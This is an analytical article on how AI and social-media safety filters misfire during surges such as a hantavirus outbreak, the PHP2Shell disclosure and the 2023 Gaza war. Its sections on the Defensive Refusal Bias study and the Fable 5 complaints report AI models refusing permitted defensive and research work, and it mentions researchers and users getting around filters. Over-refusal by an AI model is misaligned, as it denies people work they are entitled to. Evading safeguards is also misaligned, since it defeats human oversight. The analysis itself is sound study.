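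Measured precision depends heavily on this choice. Of the 4,580 flags on an outbreak day in the worked example, 4,000 are lookalikes and 90 come from people who intend harm. If half of the flagged lookalikes were dual-use questions that the policy tells the classifier to catch, precision would be 46% when measured against the policy and still 2% when measured by intent. The CDC researchers may have been doing dual-use virology. If so, a more accurate classifier would still have blocked them, and only an exemption for verified professionals would have helped.

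The same ambiguity affects the one public statement about how often the biology classifier errs. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters, Anthropic charges users for some requests it blocks before the model writes anything. Anthropic explains on its help page that the charge applies to blocks for biology and two other categories because these had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It gives no figures, and the rate for biology could be low under the policy even if the classifier blocks many well-meaning scientists.

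The help page and the August announcement also don't give the share of sessions in which a flag sends the user to another model. Without it, nobody outside the company can work out how many people a surge in biology questions would affect.

Flagged biology requests first went to Opus 4.8, according to a company note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in June. They now go to Opus 5. This is less disruptive than the pause in Opus 4.7, since Opus 5 can answer most ordinary questions, but Opus 5 has its own filters and may block the request again. The conversation also stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back can set off another flag because the original question is still in the conversation. One harmless question can therefore produce several flags, so an operator studying a surge should count affected conversations as well as flags.

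### Why Anthropic accepted false positives

The biology filter is strict mainly because of the model's ability. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and that, in its assessments, the model could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. It also cites US intelligence agencies, which judged in their 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Skilled attackers can present dangerous work as ordinary research, so a filter that allowed every request with an innocent explanation would allow theirs too. Legitimate work can also look alarming. For example, to develop the blood pressure drug captopril, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

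The biology filter's visibility was another reason for a wide margin. In the note that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. An attacker who sees each flag can rephrase a request until it passes. Anthropic had used an invisible safeguard against requests for help with developing advanced language models, but reversed that decision after criticism. Its biology filter was visible from the start, so users could tell when they had been switched to a weaker model. By Anthropic's reasoning, this visibility also meant that the filter had to block more harmless requests.

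These arguments support a strict filter, but they don't establish how strict it should be. Setting the strictness requires estimates of how many dangerous requests the margin stops and how many harmless ones it blocks, and Anthropic has published neither. An outbreak changes the balance because the same margin blocks many more harmless questions, including some from people trying to contain the disease.

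### The August revision

Complaints about Fable 5 followed quickly. Silicon Canals reported that in June a spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards had been too strict and promised to work on the false positives in biology. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that users "may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers", though this comment was mainly about the safeguard on language model development.

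The revised biology classifier reached Claude's own apps on 6 August. Anthropic had first spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules for which content to block and which to allow, to describe harmless uses in detail. Staff asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

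Users should now see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and clinicians should get more help with their work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked on Fable 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% reduction that Anthropic found in testing applies to all switches related to biology, including correct ones, but it can still help estimate the first version's precision. Suppose the first version caused 1,000 switches and the new version causes 150 on the same traffic. If the new rules allow all 850 requests that no longer cause a switch, then at least 85% of the original switches were unnecessary by those rules, and the first version's precision was at most 15%. Its precision could have been much lower, since some of the remaining 150 switches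 are presumably mistakes too.

Part of the improvement may also come from the change in rules. If the rewritten constitution allows some requests that the classifier had to block under the old one, the number of switches falls even if the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic attributes the change to the classifier's improved ability to distinguish harmless requests from dual-use ones, but a single percentage can't show how much came from that and how much from the new rules.

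In the worked example, an 85% cut in the flag rate for lookalikes would lower it from 20% to 3%. During the surge, the service would then wrongly flag 600 lookalikes a day instead of 4,000, and precision would be about 8% instead of 2%, if the other flag rates stayed the same. That would still be twenty times the 30 it would wrongly flag on a normal day, so retraining reduces the number of false flags in each surge but not the proportional increase.

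In a real outbreak, the revision would most help a worried traveller asking about symptoms. It would do little for a scientist asking how to choose a vaccine target, because that question falls within the subjects that stay blocked. The revision came five weeks after the WHO declared the outbreak over, so it wasn't tested on the hantavirus questions users asked in May.

### A Lassa vaccine in Nigeria

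A scientist whose laboratory designs vaccines with phages, viruses that infect bacteria, met a similar obstacle while working on Lassa fever. Nigeria's federal government had called on researchers to develop vaccines after the disease resurged. The scientist wanted to use the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in Nigeria to select viral sequences, and then to choose epitopes from them, the small parts of a virus that the immune system recognises.

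ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. The Chinese model DeepSeek gave much more help, and the scientist used it to complete the epitope design. The next step is to display the epitopes on phages and test them as a vaccine.

The scientist supports safeguards in biology but asks what a restriction achieves if another company's model answers the question. The restriction seems to have achieved very little for this request, since the work went ahead anyway. Anthropic's case for its strictest filter rests instead on Fable 5 giving help that a user could not get elsewhere. That argument is sound only while the other available models are clearly weaker at the task, and it has to be checked again whenever a competitor releases a better model.

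The account omits the model versions, the date and the exact wording of the requests. It also doesn't make clear whether a classifier intervened or the chatbots had been trained to be cautious. The remedy depends on the cause, because changing a classifier's threshold has no effect on refusals that come from the model's own training.

The hantavirus outbreak made headlines in the countries where the AI companies have their offices, but a global provider could easily overlook a more local event such as Lassa fever. Suppose that fifty Nigerian researchers respond to the government's call and each send one question a day to the chat service in the worked example. If the classifier flags 60% of these questions, it adds 30 flags to the usual 789, an increase about as large as ordinary day-to-day chance variation. The service's overall false-positive rate would hardly change, even though most of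 the researchers working on the vaccine would be blocked.

### Working scientists whose requests caused concern

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, presents evidence that some requests that look like ordinary research deserve suspicion. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to McPhillips's CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, this includes five biology cases in which users got around regional restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their research.

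The users were working scientists. One wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. Another was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe illness. Other cases involved venom toxins and orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. McPhillips writes that Anthropic identified about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

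Anthropic could not establish whether any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries partly for that reason, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company erred on the side of caution in every case because of the possible consequences.

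The cases weaken the argument that a filter can safely relax whenever a request reads like professional science. They also show how uncertain labels of intent are. If investigators who can examine weeks of activity can't tell whether a scientist means harm, a classifier that sees one conversation has little chance. Even after a careful review, an operator can't calculate what share of the flagged users meant harm. Hiding one's location and purpose is grounds for suspicion, but the evidence of it comes from the account and its history, which such a classifier doesn't see.

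The report does not show how common such requests are. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, and it does not say how many biology conversations there were in total, so the 35 research efforts cannot be expressed as a share. There is also no sign that dangerous requests increased during the hantavirus outbreak. Engadget dates one case to May, but none of the viruses McPhillips names is a hantavirus.

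Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, all the misuse in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5's strict filter may have kept such users away. They may also have had less time to try the model, which was available for only the last part of the period. The weaker models were useful enough for people to go to some trouble to reach them, and Fable 5 sends the biology requests it blocks to an Opus model.

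OpenAI's experience shows the risk of refusing too rarely. Its executives reportedly told staff that models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. According to The Decoder's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and some received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

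## Cybersecurity filters when a major software flaw is disclosed

When a serious software flaw becomes public, harmless and harmful requests to a cybersecurity filter probably rise together, whereas an outbreak mostly brings a biology filter more harmless questions. Within hours, people who run websites want to know how the flaw works, whether their servers are exposed and how to check that a patch has fixed it. Attackers also want to know how it works and which servers are exposed, and code that tests a patch may look much like code that attacks an unpatched server.

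Attackers and defenders can both learn what a flaw was by comparing the patched code with the old code. On 17 July 2026 the makers of WordPress, software for building websites, patched a critical flaw known as wp2shell. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the company, which sells firewalls for WordPress, saw attackers probing sites that evening. According to Tenable (2026), another security company, several public demonstrations of how to exploit the flaw appeared within hours. Observers attributed this speed to AI tools, which make it easier for both defenders and attackers to study a patch and write an exploit.

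### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 the same thing happened on a larger scale with PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, had existed for decades and let an attacker without an account run code on a web server. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who said exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

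Researchers at the security firm Calif had found the flaws in August with help from AI models that OpenAI normally restricts. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready, because such models can write exploits quickly. The companies planned to disclose them on 22 October. According to the security news site The Hacker News, details leaked two days early, and PHP published the patches on 21 October at about 14:00 UTC.

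*How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency issued an urgent warning. Officials from the United States to Japan told companies to apply the patch or consider taking their sites down, and Wikipedia and the forum 4chan took some services offline until they could patch. On 23 October the PHP project warned of a third flaw, which affected only servers with an unusual configuration, and advised administrators to turn off a feature until the next routine release. This gave many administrators a new reason to ask whether their own servers were at risk.

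The Hacker News reported exploitation attempts on the day of the patches, and two days later Booth (2026) described a surge in them in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*. By 30 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had said that hackers were actively exploiting both flaws, according to International Business Times' *Hackers are exploiting PHP2Shell flaws before organizations can patch* (2026). It is still disputed whether the damage justified the alarm, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The alarm may affect a filter more than the damage does, because worried administrators ask questions whether or not anyone attacks them.

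These reports don't show how many attackers asked a chatbot for help. Someone who copies a public exploit doesn't need AI, and one person with a working program can attack thousands of servers. Attempted attacks on servers could therefore rise a hundredfold while harmful requests to chatbots rise only a little.

There is no known public report of an AI filter blocking someone who was dealing with PHP2Shell, so any such effect is an inference. The lack of reports is some evidence against severe, widespread blocking, because programmers had complained publicly about Opus 4.7's filters in April without any event to prompt them, and PHP2Shell sent far more technical people looking for answers than hantavirus did. But there are other possible explanations. PHP's developers said that only updating fully protected a server, so many administrators could act without asking an AI. The researchers closest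 to the flaws had access to restricted models. An administrator whose question was blocked that night may have tried another tool.

### The defensive refusal study

The best evidence for the inference comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), published months before PHP2Shell. The paper analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the prompts while under attack and had permission to do the work, so it counted every refusal as a mistake.

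The researchers tested three models from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. Answers that avoided useful detail counted as refusals. The researchers compared prompts that contained any of eleven attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", with prompts that contained none. They did the same for prompts in which the student claimed authorisation, for example by mentioning the competition or the "blue team", the defending side.

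| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack words | 30.5% |
| Without attack words | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack words and a claim of authorisation | 50.0% |

Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a prompt with attack words as one without. They also refused more often when a prompt claimed authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim may act as a further sign that the subject is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often invent them.

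The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. They refused no requests for log analysis, which rarely requires attack-related terms.

Attack words explain only a small part of the refusals. Judging by the published percentages, about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one, and these prompts account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. The researchers predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.57 (0.5 is guessing) using only attack words and claims of authorisation, and 0.83 using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Refused prompts also tended to resemble one another. The researchers conclude that models refuse prompts close in meaning to harmful content. That is plausible, but the data contain no harmful prompts to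 compare them with.

### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the most striking results come from very few prompts. By the same arithmetic, only about ten prompts contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, so the 50% figure probably represents about five refusals.

The researchers' method of detecting refusals may also exaggerate the differences. Their software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", so a helpful answer on how to block potentially malicious traffic would be counted. In a check of 200 answers, the software labeled 50% as refusals, while human raters labeled 35%. If the software's mistakes are mainly on prompts about malware and exploits, the true gap between those prompts and the rest is smaller than 2.72 to 1.

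Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts with and without attack words as equivalent in meaning, but the prompts were different requests from different moments in the competition. Students who wrote "payload" may also have been asking for riskier things. The researchers tested authorisation more directly. They removed claims of authorisation from prompts that models had refused, and the refusal rate for the set fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or from about 30 refusals to about 19. However, they don't describe resending the same prompts unchanged as a control. Models' responses vary between attempts, so some refusals would have disappeared anyway.

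Not every prompt is clearly defensive, either. In one example from the paper, a student who wants to train competitors asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. Many policies would require a model to refuse that request, whatever the student's purpose.

The study measured how models answered, not how a separate classifier scored the prompts. It took place entirely within a competition, with no quiet period for comparison, so it can't show how refusals change after a disclosure. The models are also old, so a filter in October 2026 could be better or worse at telling defenders from attackers.

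### Why false positives should surge after a disclosure

Despite these faults, the study gives good reason to expect a surge in refusals after a disclosure, because many more people then do the kinds of work that the models refused most. They check whether they are vulnerable, secure their settings and look for signs of a break-in, and they can hardly describe the problem without the word "exploit".

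Suppose a service receives 1,000 defensive questions on a normal day and refuses them at the rates in the study. About 5% contain an attack word, and the service refuses 122 of the 1,000. After a disclosure, it receives 20,000 questions, and half contain an attack word. It now refuses about 21% of them, or about 4,170, which is 34 times as many as before. Most of that increase comes from the number of questions rather than their wording, so a filter that ignored attack words would still refuse far more questions than on a normal day.

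One factor could work the other way. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell et al., 2026) reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way. The effect vanished if the prompt also contained attack words or a claim of authorisation. It would do little for most administrators in the first days after a disclosure, since they are trying to prevent a break-in that hasn't happened.

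Harmful requests may rise at the same time. In the chat service example, an event raises lookalikes from 1,000 to 20,000 a day. The table adds a case in which harmful messages also rise, from 100 to 1,000, while the flag rates and total traffic stay the same.

| | Normal day | Only lookalikes rise | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 10 | 100 |
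| Harmless messages flagged | 699 | 4,490 | 4,490 |
| Precision | 11% | 2% | 17% |

When both rise, precision is higher than on a normal day, even though the filter wrongly flags more than six times as many harmless messages. An operator who watched only precision would think the filter had improved. The filter also misses ten times as many attacks, which gives the operator more reason to tighten the threshold, even as the additional false flags give more reason to loosen it.

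### Complaints about Fable 5

Four months before PHP2Shell, security researchers were objecting to restrictions on defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

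Anthropic asked the security specialist Katie Moussouris to assess the Amazon paper, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The Amazon researchers asked Fable 5 to "review the code for security issues", using open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and it refused. Fortune (2026) also reports the refusal but relies on Moussouris's account, so the public evidence comes from one outside reader of the paper.

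That refusal matters when a flaw is disclosed because a developer who learns that it might affect their code would naturally make the same request. Moussouris argues that defenders need help with the whole cycle of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. Testing is the hardest part for a filter to allow. Security teams often use a proof of concept, a short demonstration that a flaw can be exploited, to understand the flaw and fix it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. An attacker can use the same demonstration as a starting point.

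Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the government's export controls. They were not objecting to Anthropic's filter, but some feared that AI companies would now remove capabilities that defenders rely on.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (12 June) cites users' complaints that the safeguards were "overly broad" as a sign of their strength. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) says the company had expected the false positives from Fable 5's wide safety margin to frustrate users. It argues that the margin also limits the damage from a minor bypass, because the requests that get through are probably harmless anyway.

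The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon paper more than 99% of the time. The company says this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The gain in safety was probably small, because Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Moussouris was not satisfied and published a post the next day titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

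None of this shows what the filter did in October, and Anthropic may have changed it by then.

### What the policy allows after a disclosure

Anthropic later published the categories of use that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should distinguish. The classifiers should allow benign work, such as installing patches, fixing known flaws, analysing logs and responding to incidents. They should block uses with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits and testing a system by attacking it. A middle category, "low-risk dual use", includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in this category but says it still blocks a large fraction of them.

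An administrator responding to PHP2Shell could have needed help with tasks in several categories in one evening. Installing the patch is benign. Scanning the company's public websites to see which are exposed is low-risk dual use, so the filter might block it. Writing an exploit to confirm that the patch works is high-risk, and the filter should block it even if the administrator owns the server. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work until it can better limit access to known good actors. As with a virologist's dual-use question, blocking the exploit request doesn't count as a false positive under the policy.

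Disclosure can also move a request from one category to another. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, which may well have included the PHP flaws before October. Once they are public, fixing them counts as benign work on an already identified vulnerability. The company's draft scale for rating bypasses of its filters treats Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, similarly. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell would have been serious then, but would give an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects it. Help with exploiting a flaw is probably most dangerous just after disclosure, when attackers know where to look and many servers still lack the patch. A classifier trained before the disclosure has no examples that mention the new flaw, so it must judge requests to fix or exploit it by their resemblance to older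 requests.

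## Social media filters in the 2020 pandemic and the 2023 Gaza war

AI companies have published very little about what their filters flag during sudden events, while social media companies have published more. Social media filters score posts and comments rather than chatbot requests, but they also depend on thresholds, and harmless posts about an epidemic or a war can resemble forbidden ones.

### Facebook's spam filter in March 2020

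On the evening of 17 March 2020, Facebook began removing links to legitimate news sites as spam. *Coronavirus Disrupts Social Media's First Line of Defense* (Matsakis and Martineau, 2020) lists The Atlantic, USA Today, the Times of Israel and BuzzFeed among the affected outlets. Many of the links were to coronavirus news, such as school closures.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, blamed a bug in an anti-spam system. The Japan Times quotes his later explanation that a system for removing links to abusive websites had also removed many other posts, on all topics. Rosen said Facebook had restored everything, but SiliconANGLE (2020) reported further complaints over the next 24 hours.

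Some observers instead suspected that the cause was a lack of human moderators, whom Facebook had just sent home because of the pandemic. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of the company, wondered whether this was the start of machine learning "going nuts with less human oversight", according to Gizmodo's *Automated Facebook Anti-Spam System Goes Hog Wild, Blocks Links Including Covid-19 Info*. Rosen denied any connection with changes in the moderator workforce, according to PBS NewsHour's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020).

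The evidence favours Rosen's explanation over the idea that the filter failed because of a surge in pandemic news. A surge of legitimate posts that resembled spam should have caused mistakes mainly on one topic, and the mistakes should have increased over days as traffic grew. Instead, they covered all topics, began suddenly and mostly stopped once Facebook had fixed the system. A shortage of moderators could have delayed the discovery of a fault, but it is unlikely to have made a spam filter start rejecting links to USA Today.

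The large number of coronavirus posts among the mistakes is weak evidence of a shift, because so many people were sharing coronavirus news that week. If 60% of all news links were about the pandemic and a fault removed one link in twenty at random, 60% of the wrongly removed links would also be about the pandemic. A better test would compare the percentage of pandemic links that the filter removed with the percentage of other links it removed, but Facebook published neither number.

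The surge may still have triggered the bug. For example, a spam filter that counts how often people share a link could misclassify a very popular news story as a spam campaign. Rosen's statements don't describe the bug, so they don't rule this out.

Bugs can also cause such jumps without any world event. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

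### YouTube's automated removals in spring 2020

YouTube normally uses software to flag videos and people to decide whether to remove them. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company let the software remove many videos without human review. The alternative was to remove only as many videos as the remaining staff could check, which would have left more harmful ones online. YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it made this choice knowing the software would also remove some videos that broke no rules. Its parent company, Google, had warned of this in March in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*.

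YouTube's removals more than doubled from the previous quarter, to nearly 11 million videos between April and June 2020, according to YouGov. Removals for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, more than tripled. The wrongly removed videos included innocent dares and challenges. The news site MyJoyOnline reports the number of appeals, which allows a rough estimate of how many videos YouTube reinstated.

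| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |

Appeals grew about as fast as removals, so the share of removals that were appealed changed little and was under 3% in the second quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded was more informative because it doubled.

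These figures only loosely bound the number of mistakes. YouTube reinstated about 163,000 of the nearly 11 million videos it removed, so at least 1.5% of the removals were wrong. If the removals that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be 50%. The true rate was probably well below that, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. However, YouTube stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that build up against an account, for most videos it removed without human review, which gave creators less reason to appeal even wrongful removals.

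Reducing human review could have multiplied YouTube's wrongful removals even if uploads had not changed. Before the pandemic, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. In the chat service example, perfect reviewers would reduce the 789 flags on a normal day to the 90 correct ones. If the service sent the reviewers home and acted on every flag, it would block all 789 messages, 699 of them wrongly, with the same traffic, classifier and threshold.

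Human review can also keep users from noticing a surge of lookalikes. With perfect reviewers, the service would still block only 90 messages on the outbreak day, but the reviewers would have 4,580 flags to check instead of 789. Without reviewers, the service would block all 4,580 messages. A chatbot filter that blocks requests within seconds leaves no time for human review, so it blocks every lookalike it flags.

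The pandemic probably also changed what people uploaded, but YouTube's totals don't separate that effect from the loss of reviewers or the company's decision to accept lower accuracy. YouTube brought human moderators back later in 2020. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that computers lacked people's ability to understand cultural context.

### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza. As hateful comments surged on Instagram, Meta made its automatic filters stricter, then tightened them further for the Palestinian territories alone. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing internal documents, in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023).

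US senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the Journal's figures in a letter to Meta that December. Instagram normally hid a comment as hateful if the classifier rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. Meta cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the first cut worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. A Meta spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get similar results.

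If the scores were calibrated before the war, a comment that scored 25% had a 75% chance of being harmless. But a rise in the base rate could justify a lower threshold. If pure prior shift raised the odds of harm sixfold, a comment that scored 40% would now have an 80% chance of breaking the rules, so a 40% threshold would preserve Meta's usual standard of certainty. For a 25% threshold to preserve it, the odds would have to rise twelvefold.

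Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, but it's unclear whether this means all comments or only offensive ones. The 40% threshold was about right if offensive comments multiplied while harmless ones stayed level. But if both grew by the same factor, the base rate didn't change, and Meta was hiding comments on much weaker evidence than before.

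Harmless comments about the war were certainly common. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes other hidden comments that contained only hashtags such as #Gaza and #ceasefirenow. Meta confirmed that it hid the flag in contexts that broke its rules, such as comments that celebrated someone's death. Some people presumably used the flag that way, but many more probably used it to express sympathy or support. A classifier can't distinguish these uses from three flags alone, so it would have needed to consider the post that the comment was responding to.

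In the worked example, the effect of switching thresholds depends heavily on which kind of message surges. Suppose the service switches from the stricter of its two thresholds, which flags 60% of harmful messages and 1% of lookalikes, to its usual one, which flags 90% of harmful messages and 20% of lookalikes. The table shows the effect of the switch on a normal day, on the outbreak day, when lookalikes rise twentyfold, and on a day when harmful messages also rise tenfold.

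| Effect of lowering the threshold | Normal day | Only lookalikes rise | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional harmful messages flagged | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Additional harmless messages flagged | 679 | 4,280 | 4,280 |
| Harmless messages per harmful one | 23 | 143 | 14 |

When harmful messages and harmless lookalikes both become more common, lowering the threshold causes fewer mistakes per harmful message caught than it would on a normal day. When only the lookalikes become more common, it causes about six times as many as on a normal day. Meta expected more harm and was probably right, but the effect of its decision also depended on how much harmless comment about the war had increased, and Meta has published no estimate of that.

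The difference between regions may have had another cause. A 2022 audit commissioned by Meta found that the company's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. If a classifier gives hateful comments in one dialect unusually low scores, a lower threshold will catch more of them, but it will also hide more harmless comments. Better training data would be a more suitable remedy.

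Meta told its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, that it had lowered thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. But the Journal reported that a shortage of data had kept Meta from running its classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew on comments on Instagram. Lowering a threshold has no effect on a classifier that isn't running, so a policy that nominally covered all languages affected Arabic more than Hebrew.

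Meta's public announcement in October 2023 was narrower. Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) describes a lower threshold for blocking recommendations, which limits how far a post spreads but leaves it online. Meta (2024) confirmed in its annual human rights report that it had also adjusted the thresholds for automatic action. It acknowledged that lower thresholds can limit discussion of world events, but gave no numbers.

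During the same weeks, Meta relaxed another filter. Its spam systems restrict accounts that post very frequently. When use of its products spiked, Meta recognised that the event had made harmless frequent posting more common, so it temporarily raised some of these limits to avoid restricting legitimate users.

### Counting the removals

JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023) reports that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in Hebrew and Arabic in the three days after the 7 October attack. Daily removals under its policy on dangerous organisations, which covers Hamas, were seven times as high as in the two months before. More harmful posts, more harmless posts that resembled them, and lower thresholds for removal could each have contributed to the rise, but the totals don't show how much each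 did.

Human Rights Watch asked the public for examples in English, Arabic and Hebrew, and documented 1,050 cases in which Instagram or Facebook had removed or suppressed peaceful content. All but one involved support for Palestinians. The organisation says this doesn't necessarily reflect the overall distribution, since people chose whether to send in their cases. It also notes that Meta published no error rates for its automated systems.

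Most of these cases were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries. Thresholds that Meta had lowered only for content from the region can't explain removals elsewhere. Human Rights Watch also blames the dangerous organisations policy itself, which banned "praise" of groups such as Hamas and led Meta to remove posts when the intent was unclear. Such a policy catches more harmless posts when more people discuss Hamas, even if the thresholds stay the same.

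### The Oversight Board's decisions

The Oversight Board examined two removed videos in December 2023. Its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video as too graphic and then rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. Meta couldn't establish that the video showed internal organs, which its rules forbade, and said the video should have stayed up anyway because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

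The Board thought that the lower threshold "may have" made this kind of error worse, but the evidence in this case suggests otherwise. Meta's system rejected the appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so it might well have removed the video at the old threshold too. The video closely resembled forbidden material, and the caption that made it acceptable apparently didn't affect the decision. Raising the threshold does little to prevent the removal of such lookalikes when their scores are very high.

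The second case, in the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, involved a matching bank rather than a threshold. A matching bank is a store of known videos that lets Meta's software find and remove copies. A Facebook user had shared a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life, with a caption urging people to understand the horror of the attack. Meta had put the footage in a bank, and its rules at the time banned such footage whatever the reason for sharing it.

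Families then began to post the videos to draw attention to the hostages, and others posted them to answer people who denied the attack. Around 20 October Meta began to allow the footage with a warning screen, but only from accounts on a list that guaranteed them additional human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November. The Board agreed that the original removal had followed the rules, but thought Meta should have changed them sooner. This is concept shift, because the same video went from forbidden to permitted, and even an accurate estimate of the base rate would not have corrected for that change.

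As of 11 December, more than two months after the attack, Meta had not restored its old thresholds. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not the removal of graphic posts meant to expose possible war crimes. Meta had withheld account strikes for videos that its matching banks removed automatically. The Board considered this helpful but insufficient, because Meta still removed the videos.

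### Three causes of wrongful removals

The three episodes had different main causes, and none of them provides a clean measurement of prior shift.

| Case | Main cause | Bearing on prior shift |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, March 2020 | Probably a software fault | A fault during a surge of news can look like a shift |
| YouTube, spring 2020 | Less human review and a deliberate choice to remove more | Wrongful removals can multiply even if the base rate stays the same |
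| Meta, October 2023 | Deliberately lower thresholds, along with changing traffic and rules | A higher base rate can justify a lower threshold, but a surge of lookalikes weakens the case |

Measuring prior shift would have required labelled random samples of posts from before and after each event, scored by the same classifier. The companies could have collected these samples, since they stored the posts and employed people to label them. Removal counts and appeals are poor substitutes because they mostly concern posts the companies had already acted on.

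### Automated removal since then

Meta has since switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. In January 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that 10% to 20% of removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and that mistakes in the United States then halved by the end of March.

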